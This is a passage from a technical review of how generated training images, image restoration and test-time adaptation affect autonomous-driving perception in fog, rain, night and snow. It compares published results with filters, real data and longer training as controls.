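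*AtteConDA* (Noguchi, 2026) traces the use of GANs for this purpose back to pix2pix, which learns from pairs of images showing the same scene in two styles. Such pairs hardly exist for traffic, but CycleGAN needs only two unpaired collections, such as clear streets and foggy streets. It trains one generator to add fog and another to remove it, so that an image passed through both comes back nearly unchanged.

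Shapiro and colleagues at Bosch create their image pairs in the CARLA simulator. They record the position of every vehicle and pedestrian in a clear scene, then replay the scene in fog, in rain and at night. A GAN called DAUNIT learns the change from these pairs. After training, it turns real clear images from ACDC into bad-weather versions.

They also tried to make the simulated images more realistic with a diffusion model before training the GAN. The diffusion model distorts small objects, so they averaged its output with the simulator's image, giving the diffusion output a weight of 0.9 for buildings and sky, 0.3 for pedestrians and 0.1 for cars.

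Most newer methods use a diffusion model to generate the whole picture, guided by several maps. Noguchi's system derives three maps from the clear image, showing the class of every pixel, its depth and the edges of objects. A text prompt describes the new weather and time of day. Stable Diffusion, a pretrained image model, starts from noise as usual, and at each step an added network uses the maps to steer it towards a picture that fits them. Developers then reuse the clear image's labels for the generated picture.

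### Where labels stop matching pixels

Adding fog to an image can make its labels wrong, even if the fog is perfectly realistic. When dense fog completely hides a distant pedestrian, the label map from the original image still marks a person there, so a network trained on the foggy image learns to guess at objects that aren't visible. Developers can avoid this by deleting the labels of distant objects, if they know how far away those objects are.

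Generative models add errors of their own because the maps that guide them leave many details unspecified. A label map marks a region as road but omits the lane markings on it, and it merges a row of parked cars into one region. Depth and edge maps add detail, but they can give the generator conflicting guidance at the same spot. Noguchi therefore added a module that selects one of the three maps for each small region. The module reduced the depth error of the generated scenes by 16%, but objects were still missing from them.

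To measure how many objects the generated images preserve, Noguchi ran an object detector on 3,048 images from Waymo's public dataset and on their generated versions, then matched the boxes. The system with the selection module had an F1 of only 0.107. If both versions of an image contain the same number of boxes, about one box in nine has a match. The figure probably overstates the loss, since it gives rare signs the same weight as cars, and the detector may miss objects in generated snow or darkness. But in one of Noguchi's examples, a car disappears or turns into something else.

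In *FrozenDrive*, Jeong, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran a similar check on nuScenes, a dataset of 1,000 twenty-second drives filmed by six cameras. They regenerated the dataset's validation images from their labels and road maps. UniAD, a driving network trained on real images, had a mean average precision (mAP) of 38.0% on the real validation images and 21.9% on the generated ones. For bicycles, average precision fell from 36.1% to 9.2%. Some of the bicycles UniAD missed may be present in the generated images but look odd, which would also be a drawback in training data.

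Inaccurate drawing affects small objects most. If the generator shifts a distant, 10-pixel-wide pedestrian 5 pixels to the left, half of the pixels labelled "person" show background. The same shift affects less than 2% of a 300-pixel-wide car.

### Controls for a fair test

Adding generated images changes several things about the training at once, and any of them can raise the score. A fair test therefore needs four controls:

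- Both networks must train for equally long. Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Driving World Model as Synthetic Data Generator for Perception Tasks*, object that earlier studies usually trained first on generated images and then on real ones, and compared the result with a network that had only the second round.
- The comparison must include hand-made augmentation. Simple filters that darken, blur or recolour an image also make the training data more varied, at almost no cost.
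- A third network should train on labelled real images of the same conditions. Its score is a ceiling that shows how much there was to gain.
- The test images must be real and must show the shift in question. On generated test images, the network can profit from traces that the generator left in its training data. On images that resemble the real training data, a higher score does not show that the network copes with anything unfamiliar.

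### The Bosch experiments on ACDC

Shapiro and colleagues come closest to meeting all four. They test on real bad-weather images from ACDC and report scores for both hand-made filters and real training data, but they do not state whether the networks trained for the same length of time. Their segmentation network, Rein, is built on the foundation model DINOv2, so the experiment also tests whether generated images help a network that is already robust.

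Their filters are crude. The fog filter removes 40% of the colour saturation, shifts the colours towards blue and overlays 2,000 semi-transparent blobs at random positions, regardless of distance. The night filter darkens the image, turning a mid-grey of 0.5 into 0.2, and makes the colours warmer.

All the networks in the table trained on ACDC's clear images, and all but the first also trained on the images named in the left-hand column. The generated mix contains GAN images, simulator images that a diffusion model has reworked, and the filtered images. Scores are mIoU on the validation set, averaged over ten training runs:

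| Added images | Fog | Rain | Night | Snow | Clear | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.48% | 78.65% | 57.81% | 76.97% | 78.57% | 75.09% |
| Filtered | 83.32% | 79.51% | 60.61% | 77.79% | 78.20% | 75.86% |
| Generated mix | 83.35% | 78.98% | 60.48% | 77.85% | 81.72% | 76.48% |
| Real bad weather | 85.53% | 82.35% | 62.12% | 82.54% | 78.82% | 78.27% |

Training on real bad-weather images raises the overall score by 3.18 points. The filters achieve 24% of this gain and the generated mix achieves 44%, so the generative models at first appear to nearly double the benefit.

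In fog, rain, night and snow, the conditions the generated images were supposed to cover, the generated mix and the filters are never more than 0.6 points apart, and the filters are slightly better on average. The mix's overall lead of 0.62 points comes entirely from clear weather, where it leads by 3.5 points. The overall score is, to within rounding, the average of the five conditions, so the clear-weather lead adds 0.70 points to it.

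Shapiro and colleagues suggest that the clear-weather score is so high because the training mix contains many more synthetic images than there are real bad-weather ones. Longer training could also explain it. The clear-weather images are the only ones in the test without a distribution shift.

Shapiro and colleagues' network scored 78.6% on ACDC's hidden test labels. Rein scored 77.6% after training on Cityscapes alone, but the difference cannot be attributed to generated weather, because Shapiro and colleagues also trained on clear images from ACDC's own camera and streets. They also used some real bad-weather data, matching the colours of the blended images to 20 unlabelled ACDC frames from each condition.

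They also trained an object detector, EVA-02, five times on each dataset. This experiment separates the GAN from the diffusion model. Scores are average precision:

| Added images | Bad weather | All |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered | 33.27% | 32.51% |
| GAN trained on simulator images | 33.85% | 33.02% |
| GAN trained on diffusion images (ControlNet) | 32.83% | 32.26% |
| GAN trained on diffusion images (ALDM) | 32.45% | 32.20% |
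| Real bad weather | 39.05% | 36.43% |

The GAN alone beat the filters by half a point, and both versions with diffusion scored lower than the filters. In bad weather, real images beat the filters by 5.8 points, ten times the GAN's lead.

Even the half point is doubtful, because Shapiro and colleagues chose the GAN's settings using the same validation score. They tried 15 combinations of extra inputs, such as depth and label maps, and the scores ranged from 31.90% to 33.02%. Only six of the 15 combinations beat the filters, and the table shows the best one.

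The detector scored 29.9% when trained directly on simulator images, without the GAN. Adding diffusion versions of those images lowered the score to 29.5% with ControlNet and to 20.6% with ALDM, so unsuitable generated data can make a detector considerably worse.

In another experiment, generated images did not always help most in the conditions they imitated. Adding real night images to the clear ones gave an average precision of 24.5% at night. Generated night images gave 21.3%, slightly less than the 21.8% from generated rain images. In fog, generated night images (48.4%) were more useful than generated fog images (46.5%). These results cast doubt on whether the benefit comes from imitating a particular condition. More likely, any change in appearance makes the detector somewhat less dependent on how the clear images look, which filters can achieve too. The evidence is not conclusive,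 because real rain and snow images also helped more in fog than real fog images did.

### Objects inserted into real drives

Zeng and colleagues developed Dream4Drive, which adds objects instead of weather. It places a 3D model, such as a bus, at a chosen position in a real nuScenes drive and renders it for all six cameras. A diffusion model then redraws the video to give the object plausible shadows and reflections. Because the object's position is known, the software can compute an exact label.

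Inserting each of ten kinds of object into each of seven drives and keeping six frames from each video gave 420 samples. That is 1.5% of the number of real training samples (28,130). The process took less than three hours of computing and about five minutes of human work.

Their most important result concerns training on real data alone. At a resolution of 256 × 512 pixels, the detector's mAP was 34.5% after the usual training and 38.4% after training twice as long:

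| Training data, doubled training | mAP |
|---|---|
| Real only | 38.4% |
| With MagicDrive images | 35.4% |
| With DriveDreamer images | 35.8% |
| With Panacea images | 37.1% |
| With SubjectDrive images | 38.1% |
| With 420 Dream4Drive samples | 38.7% |

SubjectDrive's images seem to add 3.6 points over the usual training, but the result is 0.3 points below that of equally long training on real data. The figures for MagicDrive and DriveDreamer may not be comparable with the others. Their scores on nuScenes's combined measure, which also counts errors in position, size, direction and speed, are more than ten points below the real-only score, which suggests that their experiments used a different detector. Panacea and SubjectDrive do not have this problem, and neither beats longer training on real data.

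Dream4Drive's own lead of 0.3 points is small, but it grew at the higher resolution of 512 × 768 pixels. Zeng and colleagues also tested a simpler version there, which pastes the rendered object into the scene without the diffusion model:

| Training length | Real only | Pasted objects | Generated objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 36.1% | 40.1% | 40.7% |
| Doubled | 42.2% | 42.9% | 43.6% |
| Tripled | 43.1% | 43.1% | 44.5% |

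With the usual training length, pasting objects achieves most of the gain, and the diffusion model adds only 0.6 points. When training is three times as long, pasted objects no longer help, but generated ones still add 1.4 points. This is the best evidence that realistic generation itself helps, because pasting and generation are compared with the same training length, objects and positions. Zeng and colleagues give no error margins, but when they repeated the experiment with other sets of drives, the scores changed by at most 0.2 points.

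After three times as much training, average precision rose by 4.1 points for buses, 3.6 for trailers and 3.2 for construction vehicles, but fell by 1.5 points for bicycles and 1.1 for barriers. Inserting more objects did not improve mAP, which fell from 44.5% to 43.6% with 35 drives instead of seven. That was only half a point above real data alone. Adding copies of the 420 samples, recoloured as rain or night scenes, to the originals brought a further 0.3 points.

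The experiment tests the detector on nuScenes validation drives, which come from the same dataset as the training drives and have the same cameras and kinds of object. It therefore shows that a few well-made insertions can help a detector with rare but known classes. It does not test fog, unfamiliar objects or new cities.

### Three systems from 2026

Jeong and colleagues report by far the largest gain on shifted images. Their generator, FrozenDrive, leaves Stable Diffusion unchanged and trains only the network that steers it, to preserve what the image model already knows about weather. They took SparseDrive, a network that detects objects, maps the road and plans a path, and trained it for 100 epochs (passes through the data) on ordinary daytime nuScenes images. They then trained it for another 20 epochs, randomly replacing some images with generated night versions. A separate network received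 generated rain. The table shows mAP for object detection on real images:

| Source of night or rain images | Night | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.6% | 31.6% |
| Hand-made filters | 7.4% | 30.8% |
| DriveArena | 8.9% | 33.5% |
| MagicDrive-V2 | 12.7% | 33.9% |
| FrozenDrive | 18.2% | 35.2% |

FrozenDrive also improved planning. At night, the average distance between the planned path and the human driver's path fell from 1.40 metres to 0.93 metres.

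The first row is a weak baseline, because it seems to describe the network before the extra 20 epochs. Filters are a fairer comparison, and FrozenDrive beats them by 10.7 points at night and 4.4 in rain. This conflicts with the Bosch results, where filters did as well as generated images in bad weather. One reason may be that the filters used here were less effective. They added only 0.8 points at night and made the network worse in rain, while those of Shapiro and colleagues raised the night score by 2.8 points. The starting point may also matter, since a detector with an mAP of 6.6% has much more to learn about darkness than a network built on DINOv2.

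FrozenDrive also had an advantage over the filters because Jeong and colleagues trained its generator on nuScenes, which contains 2,863 real night samples and 5,060 rainy ones. They withheld these samples from SparseDrive, but the generator could pass on part of what they contained. A developer with labelled night images could train on them directly. Jeong and colleagues did not test this, so it is unclear how close 18.2% is to what real images would achieve. Snow, which nuScenes lacks, would better test the claim that the generator can produce weather absent from its driving data, but for snow they measured only how well the images fit a text description.

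Jeong and colleagues also used a small test, with only 12 scenes for each condition, or about four minutes of driving. The night scenes are numbered between 1059 and 1073, so several may come from the same drive. If a network's score varies from scene to scene with a standard deviation of 15 points, the average over 12 independent scenes has a standard error of 4.3 points. Differences between networks are more certain than this because all of them were tested on the same scenes, and the 10.7-point lead at night is probably real. The 1.2-point lead over MagicDrive-V2 in rain may well be due to chance. On the combined nuScenes measure, DriveArena did better in rain, with 45.3% against 44.3%.

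*AutoWeather4D* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) relies more on physics. Its system estimates the depth, surface direction and material of everything in a video, then calculates where snow would settle, how puddles would reflect and how lamps would light the fog. A diffusion model only refines the result. The labels should stay accurate because the shape of the scene doesn't change.

Liu and colleagues trained HRDA, a segmentation network, on 6,480 of the generated frames. Its mIoU rose from about 49.2% to 49.8% on ACDC, and from 23.9% to 24.1% on Dark Zurich, a set of night images. They call these gains marginal and attribute this to HRDA being already highly optimised. But an older network reached 75.0% on ACDC with real labelled images, so HRDA still had plenty of room to improve. They did not test filters or real data, and do not say whether they trained the network without augmentation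 for as long.

In *AtteConDA*, Noguchi compares the generated images with the originals but does not train a perception network on them, and names the lack of such a test as the first limitation. Realistic images that keep the originals' edges and depth may be useful training data, but *Dream4Drive*'s comparison with earlier generators shows that image quality does not guarantee usefulness for training.

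### Unlabelled recordings of real weather

Developers who lack labelled bad-weather data often have unlabelled recordings, since a fleet collects them whenever it drives through rain. *WILD SAM* (Khatounabadi, Lu and Radha, 2026) compares such recordings with artificial weather. It uses lidar instead of cameras and a physical simulation instead of a generative model, so the result applies only indirectly to generated images.

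The simulation scatters raindrops or snowflakes through a summer scene. If a particle would reflect a laser pulse more strongly than the object behind it, the point on the object disappears. Otherwise the point stays but weakens. The summer labels remain valid, except those for objects that lose most of their points.

A detector trained on summer data predicts the missing labels for the real recordings. Many of these predictions are wrong, especially for boxes with few points, so Khatounabadi and colleagues rearrange the points in such boxes to fit the shape of a well-recorded object of the predicted class. If the detector has labelled a bush as a car, the box then contains something shaped like a car, and the final detector does not learn to label bushes as cars.

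They tested both methods on real rain and snow from a dataset recorded by Michigan State University:

| Added training data | mAP in rain | mAP in snow |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.4% | 24.3% |
| Simulated weather | 20.2% | 32.0% |
| Real weather, predicted labels | 25.4% | 30.3% |
| Both | 25.6% | 31.3% |

Real recordings helped in both snow and rain. Simulated weather helped slightly more than real recordings in snow but did harm in rain, possibly because the simulation covers only particles in the air and leaves out spray and wet surfaces. The snow and rain columns also come from different detectors, so weather may not be the only reason the results differ.

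None of the methods comes close to restoring summer accuracy in rain or snow. In summer, the same two detectors have an mAP of about 56% and 57%. Using both kinds of data recovers 12% of the loss in rain and 21% of the loss in snow. The methods also differ in training length, because the full method triples the size of each training batch. The dataset contains labelled rain and snow, but Khatounabadi and colleagues did not use those labels to measure the best accuracy a detector could reach in those conditions.

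HRDA's results allow a rough comparison between generated and real camera images. HRDA scored 49.8% on ACDC when trained with the generated frames of Liu and colleagues. Shapiro and colleagues list about 65% for HRDA trained on real ACDC images without labels. The training procedures differ and the test images may too, but the gap of about 15 points is far larger than any benefit that Liu and colleagues found. The unlabelled ACDC images also match the camera and streets of the test set, which generated versions of Waymo videos do not.

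### How much generated images have helped

The next table compares each system with the best alternative in the same experiment that used no generative model:

| Experiment | Alternative | Gain | Equal training length | Real-data ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapiro and colleagues, segmentation | Filters | 0.6 points | Not stated | Yes |
| Shapiro and colleagues, detection with GAN | Filters | 0.5 points | Not stated | Yes |
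| Zeng and colleagues, tripled training | Pasted objects | 1.4 points | Yes | No |
| Jeong and colleagues, night | Filters | 10.7 points | Apparently | No |
| Jeong and colleagues, rain | No added images | 3.6 points | Apparently not | No |
| Liu and colleagues, ACDC | No added images | 0.6 points | Not stated | No |

Generated data have helped in two situations. When a known class had too few examples, carefully inserting a few hundred generated objects raised a detector's score by 1.4 points, even after the detector had trained for three times the usual length. When a network had seen only daytime images, adding images from a generator trained on real night drives greatly improved its results on a small test. For networks that start from a foundation model, generated weather has not beaten simple filters on bad-weather segmentation, and its half-point lead in detection may come from the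 choice of settings.

Real images remain much more effective than generated ones where developers can get them. The case for generated images is therefore strongest for scenes that are hard to record, such as a bus about to collide with the car. Real test images of these scenes are just as scarce, so a benefit is also hardest to prove there.

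## Experiments that repair the input or adapt the network while driving

Generated training images can only prepare a network for conditions the developer anticipated. When the car meets conditions outside its training data, restoration can repair the frame, and test-time adaptation can adjust the network. If neither works, the car depends on its other sensors and its fallback. Speed matters for all of these because the car keeps moving while they run.

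### Adding noise and removing it again

*Back to the Source* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) repairs corrupted images with a diffusion model trained only on clean ones. The method adds Gaussian noise to a corrupted image, then uses the diffusion model to remove the noise. The noise should hide the corruption, so that the model replaces it with clean detail. An ordinary classifier then labels the result.

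With too little noise, the corruption survives. With too much, the content of the image disappears as well. As the method adds noise, the factor a in the diffusion formula falls from one towards zero. Suppose a feature covers n pixels and differs from its background by c, in units of 127.5 grey levels (diffusion models usually rescale pixel values to run from −1 to 1). If one knows its shape and position, it stands out from the noise by d standard deviations:

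d = √(a / (1 − a)) · c · √n

| Feature | a = 0.9 | a = 0.5 | a = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog that brightens a million pixels by 60 levels | 1,412 | 471 | 47 |
| Sofa, 2,000 pixels, 100 levels | 105 | 35 | 3.5 |
| Small box, 200 pixels, 40 levels | 13 | 4.4 | 0.4 |

As the noise gets stronger, the small box disappears first and the fog last, because fog covers so much of the image that noise strong enough to hide it would also hide every object.

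To keep objects in place, Gao and colleagues pull a blurred copy of the restored image towards a blurred copy of the input at every step. This preserves large shapes, but fog is a large-scale change, so the guidance also preserves the fog. *SteeringTTA* (2025) describes the same problem with frost. Gao and colleagues also average the classifier's predictions for the original and restored images. Without this averaging, accuracy dropped sharply on foggy and low-contrast images.

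The restoration method was tested on everyday photographs with 15 kinds of artificial corruption at the highest strength. It raised the accuracy of a ResNet-50 classifier from 18.7% to 29.7%, and that of the stronger ConvNeXt-B from 45.6% to 49.4%. On a second set of more unusual corruptions, two of three classifiers did slightly worse with restoration than without it. Each image took 13.5 seconds to restore on an RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, and a car at 60 miles per hour covers 360 metres in that time. A faster version took 2.4 seconds and reached 27.0% accuracy with ResNet-50.

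*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) lists several successors. FDD guides the diffusion model with separate filters for coarse and fine detail, to preserve shapes and colours for tasks such as segmentation. Restored images still differ from those the perception network was trained on, so SDA also trains the network on images that a diffusion model has processed. This may improve accuracy, but it gives up the advantage of leaving the network unchanged.

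### When restoration paints over an object

Suppose the small box from the table lies in the lane, and the method adds noise until a = 0.5. The diffusion model can now complete the image as a road with a box or as an empty road. With Gaussian noise, the noisy image is typically exp(d²/2) times more likely to have come from a road with the box than from an empty one, here about 19,000 times, before accounting for how rare such boxes are. But if the training data show such a box there only once in a million frames, the odds still favour an empty road by about 53 to 1, so the model will almost always replace the box with asphalt.

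If a distant car of the same size and contrast appeared in that place in one training frame out of a hundred, the same evidence would favour the car by about 190 to 1, and the model would keep it. Restoration is therefore most likely to erase rare objects, which the perception network is also least prepared to handle. The network then receives an image of ordinary road and may label it with high confidence. A monitor needs the original frame, because the restored one contains nothing to trigger an alarm.

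In *Hidden Hazards*, Guo and Song (2026) measured how driving plans change when a camera loses sight of a hazard. They tested networks that turn camera frames and a navigation command directly into a planned path. In nuScenes scenes with a road user ahead, they added a dark, blurred patch, like dirt on the lens, either over the hazard or at the same height elsewhere in the image. The plans of one network, AutoVLA, collided with a road user in 16.1% of scenes with clean images, 16.9% with the patch elsewhere and 20.9% with the patch over the hazard. In 92% of the scenes where covering the hazard caused a new collision, the planned path was longer than before.

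They then compared repairs on 599 other scenes. AdaIR and MoCE-IR are networks trained to restore many kinds of damaged image, and ProPainter fills gaps in a video from neighbouring frames. Guo and Song's own method, TRF-G, involves no training and replaces the damaged part, or the whole frame if the damage is large, with the last clean frame. The table shows collision rates with the hazard covered:

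| Repair | AutoVLA | Qwen-Drive | Time per frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.6% | 13.4% | – |
| Filling in from the surroundings | 27.3% | 10.0% | 183 ms |
| AdaIR | 26.1% | 11.5% | 214 ms |
| MoCE-IR | 26.2% | 12.5% | 194 ms |
| ProPainter | 24.2% | 8.3% | 209 ms |
| TRF-G | 21.5% | 7.3% | 127 ms |

The three trained networks ran on an A100 data-centre graphics card, and the other two methods ran on a single processor core. For AutoVLA, repairs that used only the damaged frame were no better than doing nothing. TRF-G worked best for both networks because an earlier frame still showed the hazard. TRF-G did not significantly raise the collision rate on clean images.

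However, an old frame is a poor substitute at higher speeds. The last clean frame in these tests was about two seconds old. In the benchmark's main set of 691 scenes, the median speed was 1.9 metres per second, so the car had typically moved about 4 metres since that frame. At 60 miles per hour it would have moved 54 metres, and a pedestrian who stepped out in the meantime would be missing from the frame. In lasting fog, there may be no recent clean frame.

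### Editing bad weather into sunshine

Jadon, Niemeijer and Asano (2025), in *Test-Time Modification*, used general-purpose image editors, which need no training on driving data. A text prompt asks the editor to turn the frame into a sunny, dry scene and to keep every object where it is. A segmentation network trained on Cityscapes then labels both the original and the edited frame, and the method averages the two outputs. The table shows the mean mIoU of five such networks:

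| Test images | No editing | Qwen-Image-Edit | Flux.1 Kontext Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 50.4% | 61.4% | 58.8% |
| Dark Zurich (night) | 28.6% | 46.3% | 45.0% |
| BDD100K, night | 29.7% | 44.3% | 43.1% |
| BDD100K, mixed conditions | 51.8% | 51.7% | 54.2% |

These gains are large for networks without retraining, especially at night, but the networks started from low scores. The best of the five, Mask2Former, rose from 60.5% to 66.4% on ACDC's validation images. Networks built on DINOv2 and trained on the same Cityscapes images score about 78% on ACDC's test images without editing, so a better backbone seems to help more than editing the images, and without the delay.

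Much of the benefit also depends on averaging the outputs for the original and edited images. With Flux.1 Kontext Max, Mask2Former scored 60.6% on the edited ACDC images alone, about the same as on the originals, and 64.3% with averaging. On BDD100K's mixed conditions, using only the edited images lowered its score from 58.0% to 55.7%. The editor apparently introduces about as many errors on ACDC as it removes, but the errors fall in different places, so averaging cancels some of them. Averaging the outputs for the original and a copy that has only been brightened would show how much of the gain requires a generative model.

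Jadon and colleagues argue that editing reduces the uncertainty in the image because the editor has learned how streets usually look from a vast number of pictures. This can help with predictable content, such as a kerb under snow, but the editor can only guess at anything unusual that the original frame does not show. In one of their examples, an editor prompted to remove snow also removed a car from the road, though it kept the car when given a more detailed prompt. With images edited by a smaller editor, Flux.1 Kontext Dev, Mask2Former scored 57.0% on ACDC, lower than without editing.

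Qwen-Image-Edit took 90.5 seconds per image on an A100. The fastest editor tested, Flux.2 Klein 4B, took 2 seconds on the same card and 0.4 seconds on a B200, a newer data-centre card. It raised Mask2Former's ACDC score to 64.0%. Even with a 0.4-second delay, a car travelling at 60 miles per hour moves 11 metres before perception can begin, and the editor can process only one in four frames from a camera recording ten per second.

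### Image quality does not predict detection

Fog removal doesn't require a generative model. If the fog's brightness A and the transmitted share t are known, the standard fog formula can run backwards:

J = (I − A) / t + A

For the pedestrian 50 metres away in the earlier example, t is 0.05, the coat appears as 192 and the fog as 200. The formula gives (192 − 200) / 0.05 + 200 = 40, the coat's brightness in clear air. However, dividing by 0.05 multiplies sensor noise by 20. At 100 metres, where the coat and the wall both appear as 200, the formula returns 200 for both.

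The dark channel prior, a method from 2009, estimates t from a regularity of clear outdoor images, in which most small patches contain a pixel that is nearly black in at least one colour. If the darkest pixel in a patch is bright, the method attributes the brightness to fog. Panwar and colleagues compared this method with DehazeFormer, a neural network trained to remove haze, on their simulated *FogDrive* scenes. The detector had an mAP of 69.2% on clear images and these scores in fog:

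| Method | Visibility 165 m | 100 m | 50 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 56.1% | 45.9% | 27.2% |
| DehazeFormer | 58.5% | 50.1% | 32.7% |
| Dark channel prior | 62.7% | 55.7% | 43.8% |
| No repair, detector trained on fog | 69.3% | 71.6% | 64.7% |

The dark channel prior recovers 40% to 50% of the loss. Training the detector on fog recovers all of it in the two lighter fogs and 89% in the densest, where some vehicles are beyond the limit of visibility. The detector can learn to use faint outlines directly, without a clear image. The scenes are simulated and the detector looks only for vehicles, so the figures may differ for real fog or pedestrians.

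The most faithful reconstructions did not give the best detection. After further training on *FogDrive*, DehazeFormer's output at 100 metres visibility had a PSNR of 25.5 decibels, compared with 12.9 for the dark channel prior. Its squared error was about 18 times smaller, but mAP was almost the same, at 55.9% and 55.7%. In the other two fogs, the dark channel prior led in detection. Its output scored worse than the unrepaired foggy image on SSIM, a measure of structural similarity to the clear image. Panwar and colleagues explain that the dark channel prior exaggerates contrast, which makes an image less faithful but gives the detector stronger edges.

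Other experiments find partial recovery. *PhysDNet* (2026) presents a real-time dehazing network and tests it on real driving frames with dense artificial fog added. The fog lowered the score of a detector with no training on fog by less than six points. Dehazing recovered 55% of that loss, compared with 43% for the best modern alternative. *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026), which concerns drones, reports that dehazing usually helps a detector trained on clear images but leaves it below its clear-weather score. Training the detector on fog gave more stable results.

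A restoration study therefore needs to measure perception directly. *UDA-Restoration* (Bibi and Kamal, 2026) used a diffusion model to guide the training of a restoration network on both artificial and real damage. Bibi and Kamal report a PSNR of 31.63 decibels and an SSIM of 0.9777, and conclude that restoration improves segmentation. But they support that conclusion only with example images. They report that the segmentation network U-Net reached an mIoU of 64.9% on clean images, 49.7% on blurred ones and 52.6% in fog, but give no score after restoration. They also give no processing time, and both image-quality figures match those of their best supervised network to the last digit, which is unusual for separately trained networks.

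### Using the spread of restored versions

An unfamiliar image might be restored as a road with a box or as an empty road, but a single restored image shows only one of these. McAllister, Kahn and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Inputs via Task-Aware Generative Uncertainty*, proposed generating several familiar versions of an unfamiliar image and checking whether they lead to different predictions. They trained a variational autoencoder (VAE) on familiar images. For each unfamiliar image, they sampled several codes and used the VAE to decode them into images like those in the training data. A second network predicts from each decoded image how soon a small robot car will crash if it follows a given path.

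The car asks for help if the mean predicted time minus β times the standard deviation is below two seconds. A larger β makes it more cautious. The following invented numbers use β = 2 and four samples:

| Unfamiliar feature | Predicted seconds to collision | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean − 2 × standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of the ceiling | 5.9, 6.0, 6.0, 6.1 | 6.0 | 0.1 | 5.9 |
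| Traffic cone ahead | 2, 3, 6, 7 | 4.5 | 2.1 | 0.4 |

The VAE may give the ceiling a different colour in every sample, but this hardly affects the collision prediction, so the car drives on. If the VAE turns the cone into a wall in some samples and empty floor in others, the predictions differ and the car requests help. An alarm based on density alone could go off in both cases. The method addresses a weakness of whole-scene monitors, which can flag snow that hardly affects perception.

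McAllister and colleagues trained the system in one building and tested it on images that a remote-controlled car had recorded in another. They assumed that asking for help always prevents the crash. The table shows the share of crashes averted when the car drives by itself for 50% or 90% of the time:

| Method | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|
| VAE density alone | 23.6% | 7.6% |
| Single prediction network | 85.3% | 50.7% |
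| Single network with VAE samples | 87.5% | 50.8% |
| Ensemble of networks | 89.6% | 65.2% |
| Ensemble with VAE samples | 91.4% | 64.0% |

Density alone did worse than asking for help at random, which would avert about half of the crashes if done half the time. This is possibly because a wall fills the image with a uniform surface just before a crash, and density models often assign high probability to such simple images. The VAE samples helped by about two points at 50%, but helped little or not at all at 90%, which is closer to how a useful car would have to operate.

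The method also depends on the samples differing from one another. If the VAE replaces the cone with empty floor every time, the predictions agree and the car drives into the cone. McAllister and colleagues acknowledge that the encoder may fail on unfamiliar images and that the method offers no guarantee. In a simulator, uncertainty rose when unfamiliar cones came into view. Their images had only 64 × 36 pixels, so the results are weak evidence of how the method would handle small objects on a real road.

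### Adapting the network instead of the image

Many networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale each internal feature x using its mean μ and standard deviation σ:

x′ = γ · (x − μ) / σ + β

Training fixes all four values. Suppose a feature that responds to edges has μ = 10 and σ = 4 in clear weather, and a car's outline produces 18, or two standard deviations above the mean. Fog reduces the contrast, so μ drops to 6, σ to 1 and the value at the outline to 8. With the clear-weather μ and σ, the outline scores (8 − 10) / 4 = −0.5 and looks like background. If the network re-estimates μ and σ from the foggy images, which requires no labels or generated images, the score returns to (8 − 6) / 1 = 2.

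*Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) added a second step that adjusts γ and β to make predictions more confident. The step reduces the predictions' entropy, −Σ p · log p, which is high when the probabilities are spread over several classes. A pixel with probabilities of 60% for "road" and 40% for "car" has an entropy of 0.67, and one with 90% and 10% has 0.33. On small photographs from the CIFAR-100 collection with severe artificial corruption, the error rate fell from 67.2% to 42.6% with new statistics alone and to 37.3% with both steps, so most of the gain came from the new statistics.

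Entropy measures only how confident the network is, so if the pixel with 60% for "road" is really part of a car, Tent still pushes the network towards "road". When Wang and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits and used Tent to adapt it to house numbers, its error rate rose from 71.3% to 79.8%.

Tent can also collapse into giving every input the same label, because that is the easiest way to be confident. The risk is greatest when the inputs in a batch are few or similar. Gao and colleagues tested this with the classifier ConvNeXt-T on a mixture of corruptions. Without adaptation, its accuracy was 39.3%. Tent raised it to 51.9% with shuffled batches of 64 images, but lowered it to 1.6% when the images were sorted by class and to 0.3% when they came one at a time. A car's frames also arrive one at a time and in order. Segmentation is probably less vulnerable, because a single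 frame contains many pixels and several classes.

*Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (2022) introduced CoTTA, which tries to prevent errors from building up over a long drive. The network learns from the predictions of a slowly changing copy of itself, averaged over several altered versions of the frame. CoTTA also resets randomly chosen weights to their original values. According to *TTA-DAME* (2025), this guards against overfitting to one condition and gives the network a sound starting point for the next.

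The usual driving test takes a network trained on Cityscapes through ACDC's fog, night, rain and snow images three times in a row. *Shared & Domain Self-Adaptive Experts with Frequency-Aware Discrimination for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) gives the mIoU for each round:

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 56.7% | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| Tent | 56.7% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
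| CoTTA | 58.6% | 58.6% | 58.6% |

Tent did not help at first and then made the network worse, lowering its night score from 40.2% to 37.8%. CoTTA was stable but gained only 1.9 points, far less than networks have gained from a DINOv2 backbone. Later methods can also get worse over time. *Instance-Aware Test-Time Segmentation for Continual Domain Shifts* (2025) reports that one of them, SVDP, lost 5% of mIoU in artificial fog by the last round. CoTTA may help more under some shifts. *Hybrid-TTA* (2024) describes a test with increasingly heavy rain in which CoTTA averaged 65.8%, while scores without adaptation and with Tent fell steeply, for example from 67.7% to 45.3%.

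*TestMate* (Fotiou, Mygdalis and Pitas, 2026) corrects the labels of uncertain pixels without changing the network's weights. It uses object outlines that a small foundation model produces for each frame. On Cityscapes, a network trained on images from a computer game scored 36.7% without adaptation, 37.2% with Tent, 36.8% with CoTTA and 39.6% with TestMate. Combining TestMate with DIGA, another method that works without gradient updates, gave 42.2%. Since TestMate corrects each frame separately, an error in one frame cannot damage the network for the rest of the drive. Keeping the weights fixed also means that the car still runs the network that the developer tested.

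### Redundant sensors and time for a fallback

Radar should help most in dense fog, which hardly affects it. In *FogDrive*'s simulation, Panwar and colleagues added radar to a detector that already used cameras and lidar:

| Sensors | Visibility 165 m | 100 m | 50 m |
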